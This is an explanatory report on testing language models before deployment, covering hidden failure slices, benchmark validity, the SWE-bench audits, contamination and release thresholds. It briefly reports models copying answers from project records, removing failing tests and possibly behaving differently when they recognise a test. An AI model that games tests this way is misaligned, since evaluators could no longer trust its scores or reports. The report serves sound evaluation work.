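# How organisations find the systematic limits of language models before deploying them

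## What a systematic limit is, and how a good average hides one

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Organisations use these models to summarise documents, translate them and write software, often in volumes that no staff could check by hand. A systematic limit is a kind of input on which a model predictably makes the same mistake. Finding these limits before people rely on the model is a young branch of software testing, and much of its practice is still unsettled.

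### Who tests, and what they test

A vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, supplies the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work, such as a bank, a hospital or a translation office. Sometimes an outside tester, independent of the vendor, also examines the model. *Best Practice* (2026) addresses these outside testers and calls them crucial to trusted adoption. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union.

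The deployer knows the work, but the vendor knows the model and is the only one who controls whether it stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared the contracts and documentation of six vendors. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the vendor would announce changes. Four of the six vendors document general model names that redirect to newer versions over time. Four also offer fixed versions, but even the firmest promise of stability, Anthropic's, does not cover the safety filters, routing and default settings around the model.

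Those surroundings matter because people almost always use a model as part of an application, which combines the model with instructions, document search, filters and other software. The US standards institute NIST (2025) tests the whole application in its ARIA evaluations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise explains that testing an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, means testing the model and the surrounding software together.

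*NitiBench+* (2026) compared the scores of the same 13 models on Thai legal questions when they received the law in force at the relevant time and when they received today's text. Where the law had not changed, the choice of text moved the average score by 0.01. The right text raised it by 0.25 on questions about amended law and by 0.79 on questions about repealed law. If a deployer's document search fetched the wrong version, the error would look like a weakness in the model, but only in files where the law had changed.

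Every test of a model or an application has the same parts. A test item is an input and a way of telling whether the output is right. A grader marks the output, and may be a person, a program that compares dates or amounts, or a second language model. The score summarises the marks, usually as a percentage. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

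### Failure cases, failure modes and systematic limits

A failure case is a single test item on which the output is wrong. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of failure cases that share a cause. Both definitions follow *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents software that automatically searches for failures and groups them. The paper stresses that the groups should reflect how the model fails rather than what the input is about. Two bad summaries of tax files, for example, may have unrelated causes.

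A systematic limit is a type of failure that recurs across repeated runs and related inputs. The invented examples below follow one mistake through all three stages.

| Task | Failure case | Failure mode | Systematic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | A summary of meeting minutes gives a deadline of 3 May. The meeting had moved it to 10 May. | Eleven summaries give the first date wherever the minutes revise one. | Fresh runs, and new minutes with a revised date, produce the error at about the same rate. |
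| Translation | A German invoice for 1.500 euros, meaning fifteen hundred, becomes "1.5 euros" in English. | Several translations misread the point that German uses to separate thousands. | The misreading returns in new invoices, price lists and contracts. |
| Code | A function that counts the hours in a night shift is one hour out. | Several generated functions go wrong on the nights when the clocks change. | New requests, in other words and for other programs, bring back the same omission. |

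A systematic limit doesn't have to cause an error every time. If a model misreads one in four revised dates in meeting minutes, nobody can predict which minutes will contain an error, but the error rate is predictable. That rate gives a deployer grounds, which a single failure would not, to send minutes with revised dates to a person, change the application to remove the cause, or avoid using the model for that part of the work.

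### The arithmetic of an average

A hypothetical insurer wants summaries of 50,000 claim files a year. A vendor tells it that the model is 97% accurate, and the figure holds on the insurer's own files. In 4% of the files, the policy changed midway, and the model summarises the old terms in a quarter of these. It also fails on 2% of the remaining files, but those failures have no known common cause.

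Testers use the word slice for a describable subset of the inputs that they score separately, such as the files with an amended policy. The overall error rate is each slice's share of the work multiplied by its own error rate, added up:

0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.010 + 0.0192 ≈ 2.9%

| Slice (invented insurer) | Files a year | Error rate | Wrong summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy amended midway | 2,000 | 25% | 500 |
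| All other files | 48,000 | 2% | 960 |
| All files | 50,000 | 2.9% | 1,460 |

The model is 97% accurate overall, but that average doesn't show that 500 of the wrong summaries are of one kind, while the other 960 are scattered. The 500 are probably more dangerous, because a claims handler who trusts one will pay or refuse a claim under terms that no longer apply. Amended policies make up 4% of the files but account for about a third of the errors, and a team that handled only amended policies would be working with a model that is 75% accurate.

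Overall accuracy could hardly have revealed the problem, because amended files make up only 4% of the work and can lower it by at most four points. If the model got every amended file wrong, the insurer would still see a figure of 94%. Casual checking is little better. Someone who reads 100 summaries picked at random should expect about three wrong ones, only one of them involving an amended policy. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the sample contains no amended-policy errors at all, and a single one would look like any other mistake.

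Medical researchers described this problem before language models were widely used. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that overall accuracy could hide performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups of images. The hidden groups tended to be rare, poorly labelled, only subtly different from the rest, or accompanied by misleading cues. Amended policies are also rare, and may differ from other policies by only a single page in a long file.

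The insurer's fault is invented, but researchers have found similar ones in real models. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to a set of values and then asked only for the latest ones. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of overwritten values grew, and the wrong answers were old values. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped little. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, older information disrupted recall of newer information more than newer information disrupted recall of older. The models showed no sign of uncertainty in more than 97% of wrong retrievals. These are artificial tests with far more updates than a claim file contains, and newer models may cope better. The results make the insurer's fault plausible, but they don't measure how often a real model would commit it.

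### Why tasks that look alike get different results

A model that summarises one claim file well may fail on the next, whereas a person who can summarise one can generally summarise the other. This happens often enough that researchers speak of a "jagged frontier". The phrase comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants given access to AI did better work on some realistic tasks and worse work on others that seemed similar.

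Models have improved since then, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get a question and three close variants right four times each. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures do not estimate error rates in everyday use. The models are unusual in which questions they get wrong, but the results do not show that people are more accurate overall, since individuals working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the core questions right.

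The same unevenness appears in paid work. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October 2026 its coding agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A manager could easily group both kinds of task as "engineering help" and miss the difference.

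Part of the explanation is coverage. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, pictures all possible tasks as points on a line, with the tasks a model can answer correctly scattered along it. In between, the model has to interpolate. For a task *x* between the nearest known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

which is zero at the known points and largest halfway across the gap. The user sees neither the points nor the gaps, and spends more time in wide gaps than a count of gaps would suggest. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and leaves the 80%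 where it was. A bigger model can thus be better everywhere and just as uneven.

This is theory, and a line is a crude model of the variety of real work. The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres also arises only when a test counts spans and ignores how long people spend on them, so a test drawn from the deployer's own files, in their natural proportions, would avoid it. The insurer's problem would remain even then, because a representative sample still yields an average.

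Training also causes systematic limits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites theoretical work by Kalai and Vempala, who argued that a statistically well-calibrated language model must invent answers about rare facts at some minimum rate. Kalai and colleagues later added that common training and evaluation practices reward a confident guess over admitting ignorance. Models therefore tend to state their errors about rare facts as confidently as everything else.

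### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over directly

Someone testing a conventional claims program starts from a specification that gives the correct output for each kind of input. They run each case once and compare the result with the specification. No part of this routine works unchanged for language models.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. Vendors offer a temperature setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the vendor's servers batch requests. One correct summary is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct, and testers need measures based on repeated runs.

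Many different outputs can also be right. Two good summaries of a claim file may not share a sentence, so an exact-match program would mark one of them wrong. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem of the field: the best automatic tools for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing are language models, the kind of system being tested.

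The deepest difference is that a conventional program contains a written rule for amended policies, which a tester can find and try, while a language model has no such rule to inspect. The insurer can write "use the current terms" into the application's instructions, but that doesn't guarantee the model will do so. A model's accuracy can also depend on how a request is worded. *Jackal* (2025) tested models on turning plain requests into search queries for Jira, a program that tracks work tasks. Accuracy averaged 0.893 when the request spelled out the query field by field and 0.171 when it paraphrased the same content. Those models are now more than a year old and some paraphrases may have been ambiguous, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems. Even so, testing one phrasing of a request doesn't show whether a model can handle others.

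### From single scores to a deployer's own tests

Early benchmarks for language tasks mostly gave one accuracy figure. Researchers trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested it on another. Many of those benchmarks stayed in use after models changed, and Biderman and colleagues note that people now use them in ways their designers never planned. In 2022 a Stanford group released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which measured robustness, bias and other properties as well as accuracy. More recently the work has moved towards deployers. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) distinguishes the "frontier evals" a vendor uses to measure its models from the "contextual evals" an organisation builds around its own workflow. It concedes that frontier evals cannot reveal everything about how a model will perform in that workflow, and that there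 are no definitive processes for contextual evals yet. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a testing framework that users are meant to adapt to each application.

A deployer first judges the vendor's published scores, then builds a test set from the organisation's own files, checks the grader, repeats and varies the inputs, and searches for failures that nobody thought to test. The deployer then runs tests specific to summarisation, translation or code, and finally tests the whole application before release.

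## Judging the published scores behind a vendor's claim

A vendor that calls its model 97% accurate, as the invented insurer's vendor does, is usually quoting a benchmark. In this case the figure happens to hold on the insurer's own files, but the insurer has no way of learning that from the score. It can find out how much the score is worth by asking six questions:

1. What did the test measure?
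2. Which items did it contain?
3. What settings and tools did the model have?
4. Who ran the test?
5. Could the model have seen the answers?
6. Are the items and their marking sound?

A bad answer to an early question on the list can make the later ones unnecessary. If the model's 97% came from summarising news articles, the insurer learns little from it about claim files, however careful the test was.

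### What the test measured

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. The ability to summarise accurately is similar, so a tester has to choose some documents and a way of marking the summaries, and treat the result as a sign of the wider ability.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded what each benchmark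 was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it was scored.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which can score a date but not a summary. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

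These percentages depend on judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and vendors quote many of those.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks, but a buyer can use it too. The right-hand column below applies it to the insurer.

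| Checklist item | What the insurer would ask about a summarisation score |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Does "accurate" mean no false statements, no omissions, or both? |
| Measure only that ability | Did summaries lose marks for layout or length? |
| Use representative items | Do the documents include long files with amendments? |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Do the items come from an older benchmark or an exam? |
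| Prepare for contamination | Did the testers keep some items private? |
| Compare models statistically | How many items were there, and how large is the margin of error? |
| Analyse the errors | What did the failed summaries have in common? |
| Justify the validity | Why should success on these documents predict success on claim files? |

The researchers tried the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but wanted more clarity where people read the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Vendors often do the same thing, treating a score on one task as evidence of a broader skill with a similar name.

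Kearns, one of the review's authors, has also tried to put numbers on construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats benchmark scores as noisy signs of a few underlying abilities. Psychologists find such abilities by looking for test scores that rise and fall together. With language models that method mostly rediscovers size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict scores from a model's size, but their version ignores measurement error. Kearns joined the two approaches in a chain:

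size → abilities → scores, with some measurement error

Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law method did, and it removed the dominant "ability" that was really a stand-in for model size. The method needs results for many models on many benchmarks, so few deployers will run it. They can still use its reasoning that several benchmarks of the same ability are better evidence than one, because their separate errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the benchmarks share, so if every summarisation benchmark uses short articles, the average of ten won't show how well a model summarises a long claim file.

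### The items, the settings and the tester

SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI can repair software, has several versions with different sets of tasks, so a vendor that quotes a "SWE-bench score" without naming the version tells the buyer very little. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) compared the public leaderboards for two versions as they stood in September 2025. The median entry solved 32% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 46.6% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Different teams entered the two, but Martinez and Franch think the gap may exist because Verified leaves out tasks that reviewers considered too hard or unsolvable.

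The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to read a benchmark's items where they can. Reading twenty would be enough for the insurer to see whether the documents look anything like claim files. The Network also warns about saturated benchmarks, on which the leading models score so highly that the results no longer separate them.

Settings can change a score as much as the choice of model. Most vendors let users adjust how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and more reasoning generally brings better results at a higher cost. A score may also count the best of several attempts, an advantage that an insurer making one summary per file will not have. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, because it may limit how much text the model can take in or run a compressed version of the model.

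Some testers also use the same items to adjust their instructions to the model and to produce the final score, which inflates that score. The Network counts this among the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests, as a starting point, that testers explore with two to five items, adjust their instructions on 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, gave every model the same basic software, which works only through a command line. Most developers use software built around their own model. Using the same software makes models easier to compare but may understate what each can do with better tools. Both arrangements differ from the deployer's own application.

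It also matters who chose the settings. Companies submitted 74 of the 133 entries that Martinez and Franch counted on SWE-bench Verified, including the highest-scoring one, at 76.8%. A company's result may be honest, but the company decides which results to publish. Kearns cites research by Singh and colleagues that found selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted Chatbot Arena, another leaderboard. An independent tester has less reason to be selective. But independent testing doesn't correct for faulty items, and the industry relied on SWE-bench for a long time before anyone established how faulty its items were.

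### The SWE-bench case

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a fault or a request for a feature, that a programmer later resolved by changing the code. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before that change, and has to write its own fix.

Two sets of hidden tests then check the fix. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows whether the fix has broken anything else. A model solves the task only if every test passes. This method produces realistic tasks that a computer can mark, with little effort. However, the project's programmers wrote the new tests to check their own change, so other correct changes may fail them.

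OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Vendors then quoted Verified scores whenever they launched a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

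OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports what it found. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
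- In 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the issue described. In one case a programmer had repaired three faults in a mathematical function at once. The model received a description of one of them, and the tests checked all three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them fairly and every other task were sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and models had already reached 80.9%.

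Some models also passed tasks they should not have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the release that introduced the setting. OpenAI then tested models from three vendors, and all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. The company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

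SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, also taken from the histories of real projects. A post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Later in 2026 OpenAI audited the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the project's code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before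 seeing the software's analysis.

The reviewers sorted the problems into four kinds.

| Flaw | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct fixes fail because they differ in some unimportant detail | Lowers it |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce a requirement that the model had no reasonable way to infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading instructions | A model that follows the instructions does the wrong thing | Lowers it |
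| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete fixes pass | Raises it |

The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, compared with 200, or 27.4%, in the agents' review. The engineers also more often found several flaws in one task. The two reviews agreed on the kind of flaw in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

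None of these reviewers looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share may be higher than 30%. One contributor to the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the entire set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That estimate covers only tasks where correct work fails, which may explain why it is lower than OpenAI's.

### Which way bad items move a score

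Suppose a model correctly solves 80% of the tasks in a benchmark. If a fifth of the tasks have tests that reject every correct answer, the score falls to 64%. If another tenth of the tasks have tests that accept half of all wrong answers, the score rises by one point. The published score is then 65%, and readers cannot work out the true 80% from that figure alone.

Unfair tests can also change how models rank. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce what the hidden tests require, and so pass where a model that is better at programming would fail. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

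The best model's score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is oddly high if 30% of the tasks are broken. The sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, benefited from lax tests or remembered the answers. OpenAI's audit doesn't separate these explanations.

Lax marking is the more dangerous fault for a deployer, because a score that is too high may lead the insurer to rely on bad summaries, whereas one that is too low may lead it to reject a useful tool. Lax marking is also harder to find. OpenAI's first audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, and tasks whose tests pass bad work will rarely be among them.

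### Finding and avoiding contamination

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. The most direct test is whether the model can recite them. In its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. Another model judged how much specific detail their answers contained, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Given only one task's number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced wording from the task's description and the exact lines of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

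A model's ability to recite a test item is strong evidence that it has seen the item, but a failure to recite proves little, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or from related material, such as the release notes that helped GPT-5.2. The tester also needs to have the answers already, so a deployer with only a vendor's headline score can't use this method.

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can recognise the files and remove them from training data. This protects the benchmark only if developers do so and nobody has copied the questions elsewhere without the string.

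Another approach is to test the model on questions written after its training ended. If it does much worse on these than on equally hard old questions, it had probably seen the old ones. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. It is hard to make the two sets equally difficult, though, and a drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. The next model's training data may also include the new questions. Developers who keep working to improve on one benchmark tend to settle on methods that suit it, so a model can be over-fitted to a type of question without having seen the particular questions in the benchmark.

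Some benchmarks keep their items private. Specific Labs licensed code from real businesses for one such benchmark, described in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). The best of eight combinations of model and software succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single unusual one could shift a model's result by as much as ten points. Outsiders also cannot check the tasks for the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, notes that private methods and data are harder for others to scrutinise. A tester who runs a model on the vendor's servers sends the vendor the questions, so they may not stay private.

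In blind testing, a third party holds the private items. NIST launched a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers and other experts contribute datasets that developers cannot see. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring. The programme began with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST plans to add language processing later.

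A blind test makes it much harder to train a model for the test, but the test may still not cover the buyer's intended use. NIST itself warned that early results came from a small number of datasets and should not be taken to predict performance in all real-world uses. The insurer would find nothing about claim files in those results.

Models can also find answers during a test, even if the test was kept secret beforehand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Network lists similar shortcuts, including searching for answers online and removing tests that fail. It recommends cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it and reading the records of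 what the model did.

### What a published result should come with

Official guidance on reporting results is recent. NIST released its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and named deployers among the intended readers. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the Network's document of July 2026 still cites the draft. A final version might carry a different number, because the same NIST centre has since begun a new series for its drafts, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows.

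The draft covers the choice of a benchmark, the running of the test and the reporting of results. Executive Gov, a US news site, reports that it asks testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. The Network builds on the draft and goes into more detail for outside testers. Neither document binds a vendor, but a deployer can use them to decide what to request:

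- the exact model version, the host, the instructions and the other settings
- the number of items and runs, with a margin of error
- the full record of inputs, outputs and marks, as well as the average
- evidence that any automatic grader agrees with people on a representative sample
- an account of how the testers looked for shortcuts and for signs that the model had recognised the test, since a model may behave differently when it does

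Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, goes further and would accept no leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score calculated after testers remove the bad tasks. The second score would be especially useful to a buyer, because a model whose score drops sharply probably got part of its first score from the bad tasks.

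The margin of error is easy to calculate if the vendor gives the number of test items. A model that gets 97 out of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of about 91.5% to 99%, by the Wilson formula. With 970 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 95.8% to 97.9%. For an insurer with 50,000 files a year, the wider interval means about 500 to 4,250 wrong summaries. Both calculations assume that the items are a random sample of the work in question, which a public benchmark almost never is. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics more fully.

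Few vendors will supply everything on the list. A missing item doesn't make a score false, but the insurer can't judge the score if the vendor can't name the benchmark, the version and the settings.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. They cost a deployer little or nothing, since someone else has written the items and usually run the models. NIST suggests that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. They also test every model on the same items and mark the answers the same way, which companies seldom do in informal trials. OpenAI and independent critics found the faults in SWE-bench partly because its tasks were public and could be examined one by one.

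Published scores are most useful for cutting a long list of models to a short one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives some idea of how well this works. Maintainers of open-source projects write the marking criteria for FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. When Cognition moved from version 1.1 to the harder version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, but they stayed first and second among six leading models. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to last. A buyer who shortlisted the top two on version 1.1 would have picked the same two on version 2.0, but one who chose SWE-2 because it was less than five points behind the leader would have been badly misled.

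Small differences in score are therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another, but an organisation can reasonably drop a model that scores much lower on several relevant benchmarks. The insurer could look for tests of long documents and of information that changes partway through, drop the models that do clearly worse, and keep two or three, which is few enough to try on its own claim files.

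## Building a test set from the organisation's own work

The invented insurer has two or three models left to try, and it cannot learn from published scores how they will handle claim files, so it needs its own test. Organisations in a Singapore pilot of 17 applications were in a similar position. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that testers in the pilot rarely used ready-made benchmark data, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content.

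### Turning "97% accurate" into a claim that can fail

A vendor could honestly call a model's summaries "97% accurate" after counting either whole summaries or single statements. If the figure counts summaries, three in every hundred contain a mistake. If it counts statements, and each summary contains 20 of them, only about 54% of the summaries are free of mistakes (0.97^20, assuming mistakes fall independently).

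Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The insurer can start by writing down what it would count as a failure and in which files.

| Part of the claim | What the invented insurer writes down |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarise one claim file for the handler who will decide the claim |
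| Inputs | Complete files as they arrive, including scans, letters and policy amendments |
| Error | A statement that the file contradicts or does not support, or the omission of a fact that could change the decision |
| Unit | One summary, which is wrong if it contains at least one error |
| Severity | Critical if the error could change what the insurer pays, otherwise medium |
| Comparison | The summaries that staff write now, marked by the same rules |
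| Limits | At most 3% wrong overall, and at most 8% in any named slice |

Defining an error will probably take the longest, because two experienced handlers can disagree about which facts matter. OpenAI advises technical staff and experts in the work to write such definitions together, and to build a "golden set" of example inputs with the outputs they want. It also suggests reading 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorting the errors into types. This would show the insurer which mistakes its definition doesn't cover while there is still time to change the definition.

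The insurer also needs a rule for scoring files that the application refers to staff instead of summarising. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. That is sensible for a file with two conflicting versions of a policy. But an application that referred every file would get a perfect score and save no work, so the insurer should report the share of files referred to staff separately.

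Some errors are much worse than others. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget, which is the weighted number of failures an organisation will accept per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Suppose the insurer rates every error about amended terms as critical and every other error as medium. In 1,000 files, the model gets about 10 amended ones and 19 others wrong:

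10 × 3 + 19 × 1 = 49

Amended policies produce about a third of the errors but 61% of the weighted total. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a claims manager could reasonably object to counting six trivial errors as equal to one wrongly paid claim. Reporting the number of errors at each severity as well lets readers apply their own weights.

Whether a 3% error rate is high depends partly on how often staff make mistakes. To find out, the insurer can mix a random sample of past staff summaries with the model's and have the same people mark both without knowing which is which. It should do this for each slice, since staff may struggle with amended policies too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that human baselines be statistically robust, so a comparison with 20 summaries by the insurer's best handler would not be enough. Suppose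 that staff at the invented insurer get about 3% of summaries wrong overall and about 8% in the slice they find hardest.

Even if the model and the handlers make mistakes at the same rate, the model's mistakes can be riskier. A handler who wrote the summary has read the file and may notice the mistake later, while one who receives the model's summary may never open the file.

### Fixing the release threshold

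Before testing, the organisation sets a release threshold, which is the result an application must reach to be released. The insurer's threshold is at most 3% of files wrong overall and at most 8% wrong in any named slice, so that the application does no worse than the insurer's staff. It needs both limits because a model can meet the overall limit, with 2.9% of all files wrong, and still get a quarter of the amended policies wrong.

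IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists several baselines for judging an application, including human performance, similar products, the application's previous version and the model it runs on. For failures that would cause severe or irreversible harm, the guidance recommends a "hard gate" that allows none in the test. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires an investigation. Passing a hard gate shows only that the application handled the cases in the test, and IMDA warns that rare failures may still occur in use.

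IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing so that they can't change them afterwards to suit the results. But it lets them adjust a threshold later if they can justify the change, for instance because they have added a safeguard further along the process. This exception is easy to abuse, since a team that has spent months on an application will be tempted to find reasons to accept a bad result. The insurer could require someone outside the team to approve any change, and keep a record of the old threshold and the reason for replacing it.

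### Where the test items come from

The insurer can take test items from past records, ask experts to write them, or generate them by computer. Each source distorts the result differently.

| Source | What it is good for | Bias it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Estimating how often errors will occur in real work | Reflects last year's work, and old summaries may be wrong |
| Expert-written cases | Testing rare and expensive mistakes | Covers what experts already expect, often in unusually tidy files |
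| Synthetic cases | Producing many variations with known answers | Looks artificial, and may suit some models better than others |

Past files are the best starting point, because they contain problems that people writing test cases would be unlikely to invent, such as faint scans and contradictory letters. The insurer should draw them at random from a complete list of claims. If staff choose files that are easy to find or easy to mark, the test will probably be easier than the work. Last year's closed claims will also include few for a product launched in June. The insurer should check old summaries before using them as an answer key. If 3% of them are wrong, a perfect model could appear to fail on 3% of the files.

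OpenAI recommends using real examples wherever possible and inventing examples of rare cases where a mistake would be serious. An expert might write a file in which the policyholder cancels an amendment two days before a flood. The model's answer would be informative, but invented cases can't show how often the model will make mistakes in practice, because the expert chose how many difficult files to write.

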